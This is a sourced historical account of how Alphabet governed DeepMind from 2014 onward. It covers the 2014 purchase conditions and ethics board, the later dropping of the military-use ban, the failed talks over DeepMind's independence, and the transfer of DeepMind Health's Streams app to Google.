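# Alphabet's oversight of DeepMind, 2014 to 2023

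## The 2014 purchase, its conditions and the ethics board

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Google bought it in January 2014, and since 2015 it has belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its aim from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks as well as a person or better. DeepMind's founders thought such a system could be dangerous, and they sold only after Google had accepted terms unusual for the purchase of a start-up, including a ban on military use and an ethics board. For years afterwards they sought a legal structure that would make DeepMind partly independent of its owner. They did not get it, and in April 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's AI research group in California.

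Few documents about the purchase, its conditions or the ethics board are public. Most of the inside information comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, or from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours, so much of what the book adds is one party's recollection, in some cases a decade after the event.

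### Founders and owners

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a video game designer and a neuroscientist. He ran the company and, after the sale, was also a vice president of engineering, according to *Demis Hassabis*, a short biography from CBMM, a research centre at MIT. Legg was chief scientist. Suleyman ran the applied side, which built products, including those for hospitals. Their first large investor was the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, whose firm put in £1.4m, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Elon Musk later invested $5m. He did so to keep an eye on DeepMind's work, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023).

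Larry Page, Google's co-founder and its chief executive from 2011, led the company when it accepted the DeepMind founders' terms. He announced Alphabet in August 2015 and became its chief executive that October, while Sundar Pichai took over Google. Page stepped down in December 2019, and Pichai has run both companies since. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer at the time of the purchase, later held the same post at Alphabet until January 2020. Ruth Porat joined as chief financial officer in May 2015, added the title of president and chief investment officer in September 2023, and handed over the finance post in 2024. Pichai and Porat inherited an agreement made before either held these posts.

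### The sale

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best protection against its technology turning dangerous. He changed his mind when he saw what companies would pay for researchers. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two of his students auctioned themselves to the industry. DeepMind bid but dropped out early, and Google won at $44m. Metz and colleagues write that Hassabis saw large companies entering the market for talent and decided that he had to sell. By the end of that year Google and Facebook were both interested in buying DeepMind, and the serious bargaining took place in 2013.

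Page had seen DeepMind's software teach itself to play Atari games. Mallaby told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Page also had a family reason to care, because his father had been an academic in the early days of AI. Google could offer computing power and cash, which 9to5Google gives as the reason DeepMind sold. According to Mallaby, Musk also tried to buy DeepMind but lost out because, as Hassabis pointed out, he had no serious computers. Isaacson describes the same episode as an attempt to rescue DeepMind from Google. Musk and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money to block the purchase, and spent an hour on the phone to Hassabis from an upstairs closet at a Los Angeles party, arguing that Page should not control the future of AI.

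Accounts differ on why the founders turned Facebook down. According to Metz and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg offered them a bigger personal payout than Google did but refused their conditions, so they went to Google. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis went to dinner with Zuckerberg mainly to hurry Google along. He tested Zuckerberg by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing, and lost interest when Zuckerberg was as thrilled by those as by AI. The two accounts can both be true, but if the founders were mainly using Facebook to put pressure on Google, their refusal of its money is weaker evidence of how much the conditions meant to them.

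Google valued DeepMind by the number of engineers it employed. DeepMind had a staff of 50 to 75, about 30 of them with doctorates in deep learning, according to an Ars Technica article in Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority To Determine How Google Is*. The $650m price came to between $9m and $13m a person. That was close to the going rate, although the total looked absurd for a firm without a product. Google had just paid nearly $15m a person for Hinton and his students.

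Published prices differ, mostly because of currency. Mallaby gives £400m, which he converts to $658m, and Metz and colleagues give Google's offer as $650m. These are roughly the same price, and a second report by 9to5Google, from 2014, is consistent with them at over $600m. Fortune (2023) gives $500m, which does not match. Some accounts give $400m, which does not match either, unless it is the £400m figure with the wrong currency sign. Google did not disclose the price when it confirmed the purchase.

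Metz and colleagues, who interviewed more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, list two conditions of the purchase: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. The founders also wanted to sit on that board alongside outsiders and to keep DeepMind in London. The London condition is the only one the public can easily check. Mallaby considers it a British victory because Google went on to put close to a billion dollars a year into research there.

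Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, objected that the structure reduced Google's control over an expensive asset. He was right, but Google agreed to it anyway, most likely because of competition. Facebook would pay more but would not accept the conditions, so accepting them let Google win without outbidding Facebook. It also helped that AGI seemed far off. Hassabis himself joked in 2014 that DeepMind was still playing Atari games, and a promise about who would govern AGI required nothing of Google that year.

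Google and DeepMind appear to have written the board into a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. 9to5Google reported that the agreement gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind ever created. The Verge, in May 2021, described the board as owning such a system. Both outlets relied on a single 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, so they do not confirm each other. Control also differs from ownership in law, since it may amount only to a veto, without an owner's right to sell or license the system.

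Neither company has published the text of the agreement, which leaves important questions open. It is unclear who decides whether a system counts as AGI. If the board's powers begin only at that point, whoever makes the decision controls when the board can act. It is also unclear whether the parties could amend the agreement, and whether that required the founders' consent or only DeepMind's. Once Google owned all of DeepMind's shares, it could ordinarily appoint DeepMind's directors and so control both sides of a contract between them, and companies under one owner rarely sue each other. A clause giving the founders or an outside body the right to enforce the terms would have addressed this problem, but nobody has reported one.

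### The ethics board

News of the board leaked within days of the purchase, and Google did not explain it. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013, one of them with American military contracts, and asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on an ethics board. They acknowledged that the answer might be dull and that people gossip when they lack information. Later in 2014, Hassabis was still setting up the board "inside Google", according to a report quoted by 9to5Google.

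The ethics board met on 14 August 2015, four days after Page announced Alphabet, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at his rocket company, SpaceX. Metz and colleagues attribute the date and room to three people familiar with the meeting. Isaacson, who calls the body a "safety council", names Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among those present. He writes that the council never met again and that Musk came away thinking it was worthless. His chronology is imprecise, though. He writes that Musk responded to the meeting by seeking out President Obama, but Musk saw Obama in May 2015, three months before the date that Metz and colleagues give.

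The meeting failed because of who attended. Musk had wanted to stop the sale, and he had fallen out with Page over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Within months he and Sam Altman had founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and Hoffman later sat on its board. Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would build AGI together in one careful project. Mallaby, in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Book review*, writes that Hassabis was also angry for a simpler reason. He had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they had used what they learned there about DeepMind's plans against him. That is Hassabis's account, while Musk's is that Page was cavalier about safety and the council changed nothing. On either account, the outsiders whom the founders had wanted as a check on Google became DeepMind's competitors, and Google gained an argument against involving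 outsiders again.

In January 2016 Hassabis said that the ethics board had convened. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) also puts the first meeting in early 2016, and says that the members and their agenda were still unknown. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with a meeting in August 2015. Hassabis described the 2016 board as an internal one of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, which does not sound like the group at SpaceX. Google may well have replaced the first board with a second and kept the name. Hassabis also said that the members' names would probably be made public soon, but they never were.

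Suleyman said he was uneasy about this. Nature World News (2016) reports that when asked what gave Google the right to choose the board without any oversight, he replied that he had asked Page the same question. He also said that the risks the board was meant to address were decades away. In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit on the social effects of AI, which Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, introduced by arguing that technologists must take responsibility for the effects of their work. The unit was separate from the promised board and had no power over Google. By 2021, when the founders' talks with Google about independence had ended, oversight of DeepMind's work was passing to Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. The Verge, citing the Wall Street Journal reporter Parmy Olson, described that council as staffed mostly by senior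 Google executives.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design problem into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has.

Accounts of the purpose of DeepMind's board differ widely. The headline in Afflictor gave it authority over how Google could use AI research. The Verge wrote that it was meant to ensure fair deployment of the technology, and Metz and colleagues wrote that it was meant to prevent harm after the sale. The board's most definite power in these accounts is over AGI, and nobody has described how it was to carry out the broader duties. The duties that Schuett and colleagues discuss mostly concern the present, such as reviewing a model before its release, checking how the company manages risk, or advising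 directors on a military partnership. A board builds knowledge and habits by doing such work, and it has little chance to do so if its firmest power begins only with AGI. Most of the executives who agreed to this arrangement ended their careers before that power could apply.

An external ethics board that is a separate legal entity can bind a company by contract, though a company that ignores it faces at most a claim for breach of contract. An internal board cannot enforce anything, and management can dissolve it at will. DeepMind's board seems to have been an unusual mixture, since it was backed by a contract but sat within Google. Schuett and colleagues, two of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote that Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board able in practice to make binding decisions. Their DeepMind example is a separate internal review committee that played a part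 in the release of the protein-folding system AlphaFold.

On membership, they warn that a bad first set of appointments can make a board fail. They had in mind Google's external AI council of 2019, which closed a week after its announcement amid protests over two members, but the warning applies equally to the SpaceX meeting. Page and Schmidt sat on a board meant to restrain their own company, and at least one outside member had tried to stop that company from buying DeepMind. The founders later proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, which would at least have fixed the balance of membership.

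Nobody has reported that the ethics board had a budget, staff or a right to see documents. Its secrecy did more harm than its lack of money. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board without legal power can still publish its decisions, or its members can resign in public. When Axon, the maker of Tasers, announced armed drones for schools without consulting its ethics board, nine of the eleven members resigned, and the public knew why. The public had no way to notice if anyone resigned in protest from DeepMind's ethics board, although DeepMind did name the members of the Independent Review Panel that scrutinised its health work.

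### The ban on military use

The other condition was a plain prohibition that did not need a board, and for a few years those involved acted as though it was in force. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* records that DeepMind, in its evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, raised the danger of AI in lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without human control. In 2018 the three founders, and DeepMind as an organisation, signed a public pledge to take no part in developing or using such weapons. That year Google's employees also protested against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the Pentagon. Google gave the project up and published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms.

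The principles were broader than the 2014 condition because they covered all of Google, but they were also less strict. The founders' condition had excluded any military use, while the principles excluded weapons but let Google sell other products and services to armed forces. Because the principles were Google's own policy, the company could also change them alone.

Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. An interviewer later reminded him that he had signed a contract in 2014 under which Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he had not, arguing that the world had become more dangerous, that democratic values could no longer be taken for granted, and that companies needed to work with governments. He said the principles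 had not changed because their core had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. He did not dispute that the contract had existed or say what had become of it.

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, a rival AI company, drop contract terms against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It wanted every supplier to accept "all lawful use". Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from agreeing, and has since published an account of the attempt. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner also wrote 25 pages of draft contract language, to be overseen by a review body of senior staff. He sent the draft to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy people. Turner says they never gave him an assessment. Managers kept telling him that the leadership would not sign such a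 deal.

In late April 2026, news reports said that Google had signed an agreement that covers classified work and lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement states that the system is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to the same reports, it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google has told critics that providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support national security. Turner, who resigned over the deal, regards the limits as empty because "should not" is not binding, and he points out that Google is unlikely to see what happens on a classified network.

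Turner is a party to the dispute, and he says himself that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations, but the contract terms come from the press rather than from him. He also reports a fact that weakens his case: in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google pulled out of a $100m Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, though the official reason was a lack of resources. So Google could still turn down a particular weapons project, even though it had given up the general rule.

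No public evidence shows that the 2014 condition was ever legally binding. Metz and colleagues report that the founders insisted on it and that Google bought the company, which shows that there was a promise but not what form it took. The closest thing to confirmation is the interviewer's remark about a contract, which Hassabis did not dispute or expand on. The reported contents of the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement concern AGI, and no report places the military ban in that document. No founder has publicly accused Google of a breach, and Google has never publicly announced that the founders released it from the condition. Since the 2023 merger, it would also be hard to say which technology the ban covered, because Google DeepMind builds Gemini, the models that Google sells widely. Even if an enforceable clause exists, Hassabis is the person best placed to invoke it, and he put his name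 to the 2025 change.

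## Talks over DeepMind's independence, 2015 to 2021

Hassabis wanted an ethics board from Google, and during the 2013 negotiations he also pressed for DeepMind to operate as a separate entity, according to Hodson's 2019 article in *1843*, *DeepMind and Google*. The creation of Alphabet in August 2015 gave DeepMind's founders a reason to raise the matter again. The talks that followed, which DeepMind code-named Project Mario, went through several plans and ended in April 2021 with Alphabet still owning DeepMind.

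Two journalists supply most of the public evidence. Parmy Olson broke the story in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 and returned to it in her 2024 book *Supremacy*. Mallaby's account is more detailed. He drew on Hassabis and, according to his publisher, Penguin Random House, on detractors including Suleyman, whom it calls Hassabis's "estranged cofounder". Their estrangement makes the two founders a better check on each other, but they were on the same side in these talks, and Google's executives have said far less in public.

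### An Alphabet bet with a board of nine

Alphabet's structure let parts of Google become separate companies within the group, as the life sciences firm Verily and the self-driving car firm Waymo did. Olson told the podcast Keen On America in November 2024 that DeepMind's founders understood their company could do the same. Under the plan of 2015 and 2016, DeepMind would have become an Alphabet bet, a business that Alphabet owns but runs separately from Google. Alphabet would have kept the shares and continued to fund DeepMind. Only the governance would have changed, with a 3-3-3 board made up of three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

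If this board had decided by simple majority, a motion would have needed five of the nine votes. In a dispute, DeepMind's three members would have needed the support of two independents to win, as would Alphabet's three. If one independent had abstained and the other two had split, the vote would have been tied at four to four and the motion would have failed. The board could have settled disputes between the laboratory and its owner, but the three independents could not have passed a motion alone or blocked one that the other six members supported.

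The actual voting rules are not public, and a different rule would change the result. If a motion needed two thirds of the votes, either side would need all three independents to pass it, which would favour whoever wanted to leave things as they were. The result would also depend on who chose the independents and whether Alphabet kept a veto over the budget.

Because Alphabet owned all of DeepMind's shares, it could also have replaced any directors who outvoted it on the 3-3-3 board, unless DeepMind's constitution protected their seats. The board's independence would have depended on such protections for as long as Alphabet owned DeepMind, which helps to explain why the founders went on to look for a form of company without shareholders.

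### The global interest company and the walk-away plan

DeepMind's founders called their proposed company a global interest company. It would have a charter instead of shareholders and would be a company limited by guarantee, a legal form common among British nonprofits. Such a company has no shares, and its members each promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails. Under the founders' plan, it would also pay no dividends.

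Olson told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that the model was something like an NGO or a United Nations body. The founders wanted eminent outsiders on its board so that no single corporation would control AGI if DeepMind built it. They approached Barack Obama, Al Gore, and people connected to the UN and to universities. Olson says some of them agreed to serve, but she does not say which.

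Removing the shareholders would have only partly fixed the weakness of the 3-3-3 board. The members of a company limited by guarantee can usually appoint and dismiss its directors and rewrite its constitution, so power would have passed to the members. If Alphabet had been the only member, little would have changed. A charter also needs someone with the standing and the will to enforce it, which the 2014 agreement on the ethics board seems to have lacked.

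In case Google refused to let DeepMind go, the founders planned to leave, take as many of their staff as they could, and start a new company. Alphabet would have kept the old DeepMind and its shares but would have had no stake in the new company, and the founders could have written its rules themselves. They aimed to raise $5bn from outside backers, of which Reid Hoffman committed $1bn.

Hoffman was a surprising source of money because he had attended the ethics board's meeting at SpaceX and then backed OpenAI, which had made Hassabis feel betrayed. He was still a plausible one, since in 2022 he and Suleyman founded another AI company, Inflection, which had raised over a billion dollars by the time Suleyman spoke to Wiblin in September 2023 (*Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*). DeepMind's founders would still have had to find the other $4bn, at a time when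 almost nobody had put that much into an AI laboratory without a product.

The legal obstacles were at least as serious as the financial ones:

- **Employment contracts.** Senior staff owe their employer notice and loyalty while they work for it. Executives who recruit their own colleagues for a rival before they have left invite a lawsuit.
- **Non-competes.** California refuses to enforce clauses that stop people from joining a competitor. English courts will enforce them if they are no wider than the employer reasonably needs, and most of DeepMind's people were in London.
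- **Intellectual property.** An employer normally owns what its staff invent and write at work. The new company would have had the researchers but not their code, and Google could have argued over anything that resembled it.

Google could have used any of these to delay a new laboratory for months or years, during which other employers could have tried to hire its researchers. The plan was most useful as a threat. Google had bought DeepMind for its people and based the price on how many there were, so a mass departure would have destroyed much of what it had paid for. But Google's lawyers could also read the contracts, so Google had reason to doubt the threat.

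### Page, Pichai and the announcement at Aviemore

Alphabet's leaders disagreed, and Page supported the founders. Olson describes a special bond between Page and Hassabis, and says Page gave DeepMind a good deal of independence because he trusted what Hassabis was doing. Page also had less to lose than Pichai, because if DeepMind became a bet, it would leave Google, which Pichai ran, but remain part of Alphabet, which Page ran.

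Pichai argued that AI was central to Google's products, so Google could not treat its best AI laboratory as a side venture. *Book review* notes that Mallaby describes considerable tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017, and it calls Pichai "a bit myopic" about what AI could become. In the reviewer's view, Google's founders understood AI's future better but were no longer active enough in the company to offset him. This criticism is a little unfair to Pichai. He had said publicly that AI was the key to Google's future, and he cared about what it would do for search and phones within a few years, while Hassabis was thinking about AGI. The value Pichai saw in AI also gave him more reason to keep DeepMind.

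The founders also had messages from Drummond, who had been chief legal officer since before the purchase and was among the executives best placed to know what Google had promised. But neither Page's support nor Drummond's messages amounted to a contract, and Pichai ran the business that earned nearly all of Alphabet's money.

In 2017 Pichai proposed to split DeepMind into Research, which worked towards AGI, and DeepMind Applied, Suleyman's product division. Neither half could support itself, so Alphabet would have had to fund both whatever their legal form. But the ownership and governance of each half would have been decided separately, and Google could have kept tight control of one while giving the other more independence. The founders' argument for independence concerned the control of AGI, and independence for Applied alone would not have addressed this. A split would also have divided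 the founders' interests, since Hassabis worked mainly in Research and Suleyman in Applied.

*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of Olson's Journal story, mentions a partial spin-out among the options but attributes the idea to DeepMind's leaders. This may refer to the same negotiation, described from DeepMind's side, or to a separate proposal.

In June 2017 the founders took DeepMind's staff to Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands, and told them that DeepMind would become a separate organisation. According to Olson, the staff loved the idea. But Google had not signed the deal the founders announced. It returned their proposal with its own deletions and additions marked on the text.

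The announcement may have been a tactic as well as a sign of confidence. Once several hundred researchers expected independence, Google would disappoint all of them if it refused, and some might leave. The announcement also put the founders under pressure, because their credibility with the staff now depended on an outcome they did not control.

### The term sheet of 2018

For a while the talks seemed to have succeeded. Olson reports that Google signed a term sheet, dated early 2018, in which it agreed to fund the new organisation with $15bn over ten years. DeepMind would have become a global interest company with no shareholders, governed by a board that included distinguished outsiders.

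The sum came to $1.5bn a year, more than twice the £477m (about $660m) that DeepMind lost in 2019. At $1.5bn a year, the $5bn of the walk-away plan would have lasted a little over three years. Olson likens the money to an endowment, which a university owns outright and can live off even during a dispute with the donor. If Google was to pay in instalments, however, DeepMind would have depended every year on a company that no longer owned it and might have come to regret the deal.

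A term sheet lists the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contracts, and most of its terms are usually not binding. In Mallaby's account, the agreed plan fell through in the spring of 2018. That April, John Giannandrea, who ran both search and AI at Google, left for Apple. Google immediately put Jeff Dean in charge of its AI work, but it had just lost its most senior AI executive to a rival, which made it a bad time to give up ownership of its other large group of AI researchers. This is the likeliest reason Giannandrea's departure could undo the plan. Google withdrew without any reported payment to DeepMind or claim in court, which also suggests that the agreement was weak.

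### The end of the talks

Hassabis told the staff on a video call in late April 2021 that the talks were over. Olson's story appeared on 21 May. By her account, the founders had asked for a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were trying to build. According to The Verge's summary of her report, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind.

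This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Google could not get back what it had already spent, whichever structure it chose. A better objection is that Google would have gone on paying for research whose results somebody else controlled. It could have asked for a licence to use those results in return, but a licence covers only what its drafters thought of, and a board with a duty to humanity might one day have refused Google the most valuable thing DeepMind ever made. The founders intended the structure to give the board that power.

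Hassabis also told staff that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council would review DeepMind's work. In replies reported in Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), Google pointed out that Suleyman, who had by then moved from DeepMind to Google, already sat on the council, and DeepMind said that its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, would join. Neither company mentioned independent members. DeepMind would have one current and one former executive on a body dominated by its owner, whereas the 3-3-3 plan would have given it a third of the seats and Alphabet no majority.

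In a carefully worded statement to The Verge, DeepMind said that it had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and that it enjoyed "operational autonomy". A bet would have been a structure within the group, but a company without shareholders, governed by outsiders, would hardly have belonged to it. Operational autonomy means that DeepMind could choose its own research and run its own staff, which was never the subject of the talks.

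Olson's and Mallaby's accounts agree in outline, but their dates are hard to reconcile. Olson said in a 2024 interview with Keen On America that Google signed the term sheet, the founders waited for it to take effect, and Google changed its mind during the Covid pandemic. In Mallaby's account, the agreed plan had fallen through two years before the pandemic. Both could be right if the two sides kept negotiating over something smaller after April 2018 and DeepMind's staff kept hoping for the original plan. Olson was speaking from memory, and her dates were imprecise. She put the purchase of DeepMind in 2015 and was unsure whether Hassabis broke the news in April 2020 or April 2021, which her own Journal story settles.

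The record is thinnest from 2019 to 2021. It is unclear what the founders were still asking for, whether Google made a final offer, and who made the decision. Olson assumes it was Pichai but says she does not know. Changes in leadership make this a reasonable guess. By February 2020 Page and Drummond had both left their posts, and Suleyman had gone on leave from DeepMind during 2019. Pichai, who had opposed the spin-out as head of Google, now also ran the parent company that would have had to approve it. Hassabis had lost his ally. He had also lost Suleyman, who *Book review* says was the founder keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

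### The founders' verdict

Hassabis and Suleyman have both since concluded that the talks were futile. Hassabis now puts little faith in governance structures and more in taking part in important decisions. Suleyman told Wiblin that he had spent a huge part of his ten years at DeepMind trying to build in outside oversight, which he said those in power naturally don't want, and that the effort had been "a pretty painful exercise".

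His own example is Google's external AI council of 2019. Suleyman says it took two years to set up, had no legal power to block a technology, and would have seen only what the company chose to show it. He blames its collapse on campaigners on Twitter and at universities who objected to one member. But more than two thousand Google employees also signed a petition against that member, and Google then dissolved the council. Google could have ignored the council even if it had survived, and never completed an agreement that would have let outsiders overrule the company.

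Suleyman's remark about power explains the failure better than the idea that governance structures are useless. DeepMind never tried the global interest company, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The founders tried to persuade Alphabet, which owned all the shares, to give up control voluntarily and pay $15bn as well. After the sale, they could only ask or threaten to leave. Their best chance to demand a structure had been in 2013, when Google and Facebook both wanted the company. They could then have asked for a golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions, and placed it with an outside trust.

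The founders might also have stayed independent. *Book review* points to OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that a company outside the giants could raise enough money, though with difficulty. Olson, who is more pessimistic, told Hendrix that the outcome may have been inevitable, because AGI research costs so much that its developers end up depending on large technology companies whatever they intended. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and was moving away from that structure when she spoke. If she is right, a golden share would have protected DeepMind from Google's orders, but DeepMind would still have needed Google's computers. The founders' experience doesn't show which view is right, because Google turned them down before money could become the problem.

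Hassabis's alternative, a seat at the table, also has a weakness, because it lasts only as long as the person holding it keeps his position. DeepMind had already learned this when Page left. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reported that several engineers feared the change was breaking down the barrier between DeepMind and Google. Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research. The engineers may be wrong, but DeepMind has no charter or independent board that could reassure them.

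Hassabis has not entirely given up on formal oversight. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 post that calls the conditions of DeepMind's sale "a cautionary tale", discusses his proposal for a Frontier AI Standards Body within the US government. The body would be modeled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, and would cover every company whose models pass certain technical benchmarks. Google could lobby against it, but if Congress gave it legal force, Google could not reject it as it rejected the global interest company.

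## DeepMind Health's move into Google and Suleyman's departure

During the talks over independence, which concerned a technology that did not yet exist, DeepMind was handling the medical records of 1.6 million people. Suleyman appointed a panel of outsiders to scrutinise that work. Unlike the ethics board, the panel published its findings. It lasted until Google took over the health business.

### DeepMind Health and Streams

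Clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, approached DeepMind in July 2015. The company founded DeepMind Health in February 2016. Part of the new unit did research, training AI systems on medical scans after hospitals had removed the patients' identities. It worked with Moorfields Eye Hospital on detecting eye disease, and with University College London Hospitals on outlining head and neck tumours before radiotherapy, a task that takes an expert about four hours. A project on breast cancer screening followed in 2017.

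The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app for doctors and nurses, which needed records that identified patients. It was first used for acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys that affects 13 to 18% of people admitted to hospital and causes few early symptoms. The main warning sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. NHS England already had a standard algorithm for detecting the rise, but staff had to find time to look up the results, which could cause delays of hours or days. Streams sent the algorithm's alerts to a clinician's phone, and at the Royal Free a dedicated team responded to them.

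The Streams app used no AI. The law firm Linklaters, which audited the project in 2018, attributed the app's benefits to a well-designed interface and solid data management, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. Hospitals at first got the app for free, but in 2018 DeepMind said it would charge them a fair fee and, where possible, tie payments to measured improvements in patients' health.

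### The Royal Free's records

The Royal Free signed the original contract on 30 September 2015 with Google UK Limited, an affiliate of DeepMind, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. That autumn the trust transferred the records of about 1.6 million people who, in the previous five years, had attended its hospitals or had blood tested by its laboratories. A live feed then added new data until September 2017.

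The contract let Google and DeepMind use the records beyond the patients' own care, to develop and prove capabilities that would help their future business, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024). In 2015 DeepMind applied for ethical approval to use AI on the data. It has always maintained that it never used AI on the data, TechCrunch reports, and that it soon found that clinicians had more basic problems to solve.

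*New Scientist* drew attention to the arrangement in April 2016. That November the Royal Free and DeepMind replaced the contract with a narrower one, which DeepMind published.

On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. It made no such finding against DeepMind. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) explains that the trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their data to test the app, and that patients would not reasonably have expected this. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), the trust had breached at least four of the act's eight principles. The trust should have assessed the privacy risks before sending any data, and the ICO considered 1.6 million records neither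 necessary nor proportionate for the test.

The ICO ruled against the Royal Free because the trust was the data controller, the party that decides how to use personal data, and so had the legal duty to inform patients. DeepMind was a data processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000 but instead asked it to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit. Linklaters carried out the audit and found in 2018 that the Royal Free's use of Streams was by then lawful, though it recommended improvements.

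DeepMind accepted some blame, saying it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, and had thought too much about what clinicians wanted and too little about its accountability to patients and the public.

### The Independent Review Panel

DeepMind announced the panel together with DeepMind Health in February 2016, well before the ICO's ruling. Suleyman personally chose its nine members, none of whom had worked with him before. They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Suleyman wrote that he wanted angry, critical people "to yell at us". The members elected Julian Huppert, a former MP, as their chair.

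The first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) sets out the panel's powers. Members signed no confidentiality agreements, could speak freely to the press, and saw DeepMind's contracts without redactions. They set their own agenda and hired experts without the company's approval. DeepMind funded this work with a budget of £50,000 a year, which the panel overspent by £9,315 in its first year. Members received only travel expenses. They could not stop a project or force DeepMind to follow a recommendation, so their influence depended on publicity.

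The 2017 report was largely favourable. The panel's lawyers found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its agreements with the Royal Free or breached confidence. The panel's security consultants found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. But the panel criticised the original contract as unclear and said DeepMind had done too little to explain to the public its links with Google.

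The following year, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) examined those links. It asked what would happen if Alphabet told DeepMind Health to break a promise, or if a new chief executive dropped the promises. Many of these promises went beyond what the law required, so the law would not preserve them. The panel urged DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from both DeepMind and Alphabet, and to find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. DeepMind's founders had been seeking similar protection for the whole company.

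The panel was also concerned that DeepMind Health had not settled how it would make a profit, and warned that the public would suspect a hidden motive until it explained its plans. News coverage reproduced in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent* says that the panel feared DeepMind would use its access to data to earn monopoly profits. In the report itself, the panel warned of "excessive monopoly power", meaning that hospitals might become locked into DeepMind's systems and unable to leave even when staying made no financial or clinical sense. The panel considered this a danger "even apart from its connections with Alphabet", though any monopoly profits would still have gone to Alphabet as the owner. In a separate principle, the panel opposed excessive profits from the public sector. It was encouraged that Streams used open data standards, which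 would make it easier for a hospital to switch.

By then the panel's independence was under some strain. Members had found the unpaid workload unsustainable, so they proposed that DeepMind pay each of them £6,157 a year. They also agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. The chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but Suleyman, the head of DeepMind's applied division, would have the final say. These concessions were modest, but they made the panel more dependent on Suleyman's goodwill.

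### The transfer to Google

On 13 November 2018, five months after the panel's warning, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google Health, a new division of Google. The team would stay in London under Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon. DeepMind would keep its medical research, including the work on eye disease and breast cancer. The split resembled the one between Research and Applied that Pichai had proposed in 2017, although it moved only one of Applied's businesses.

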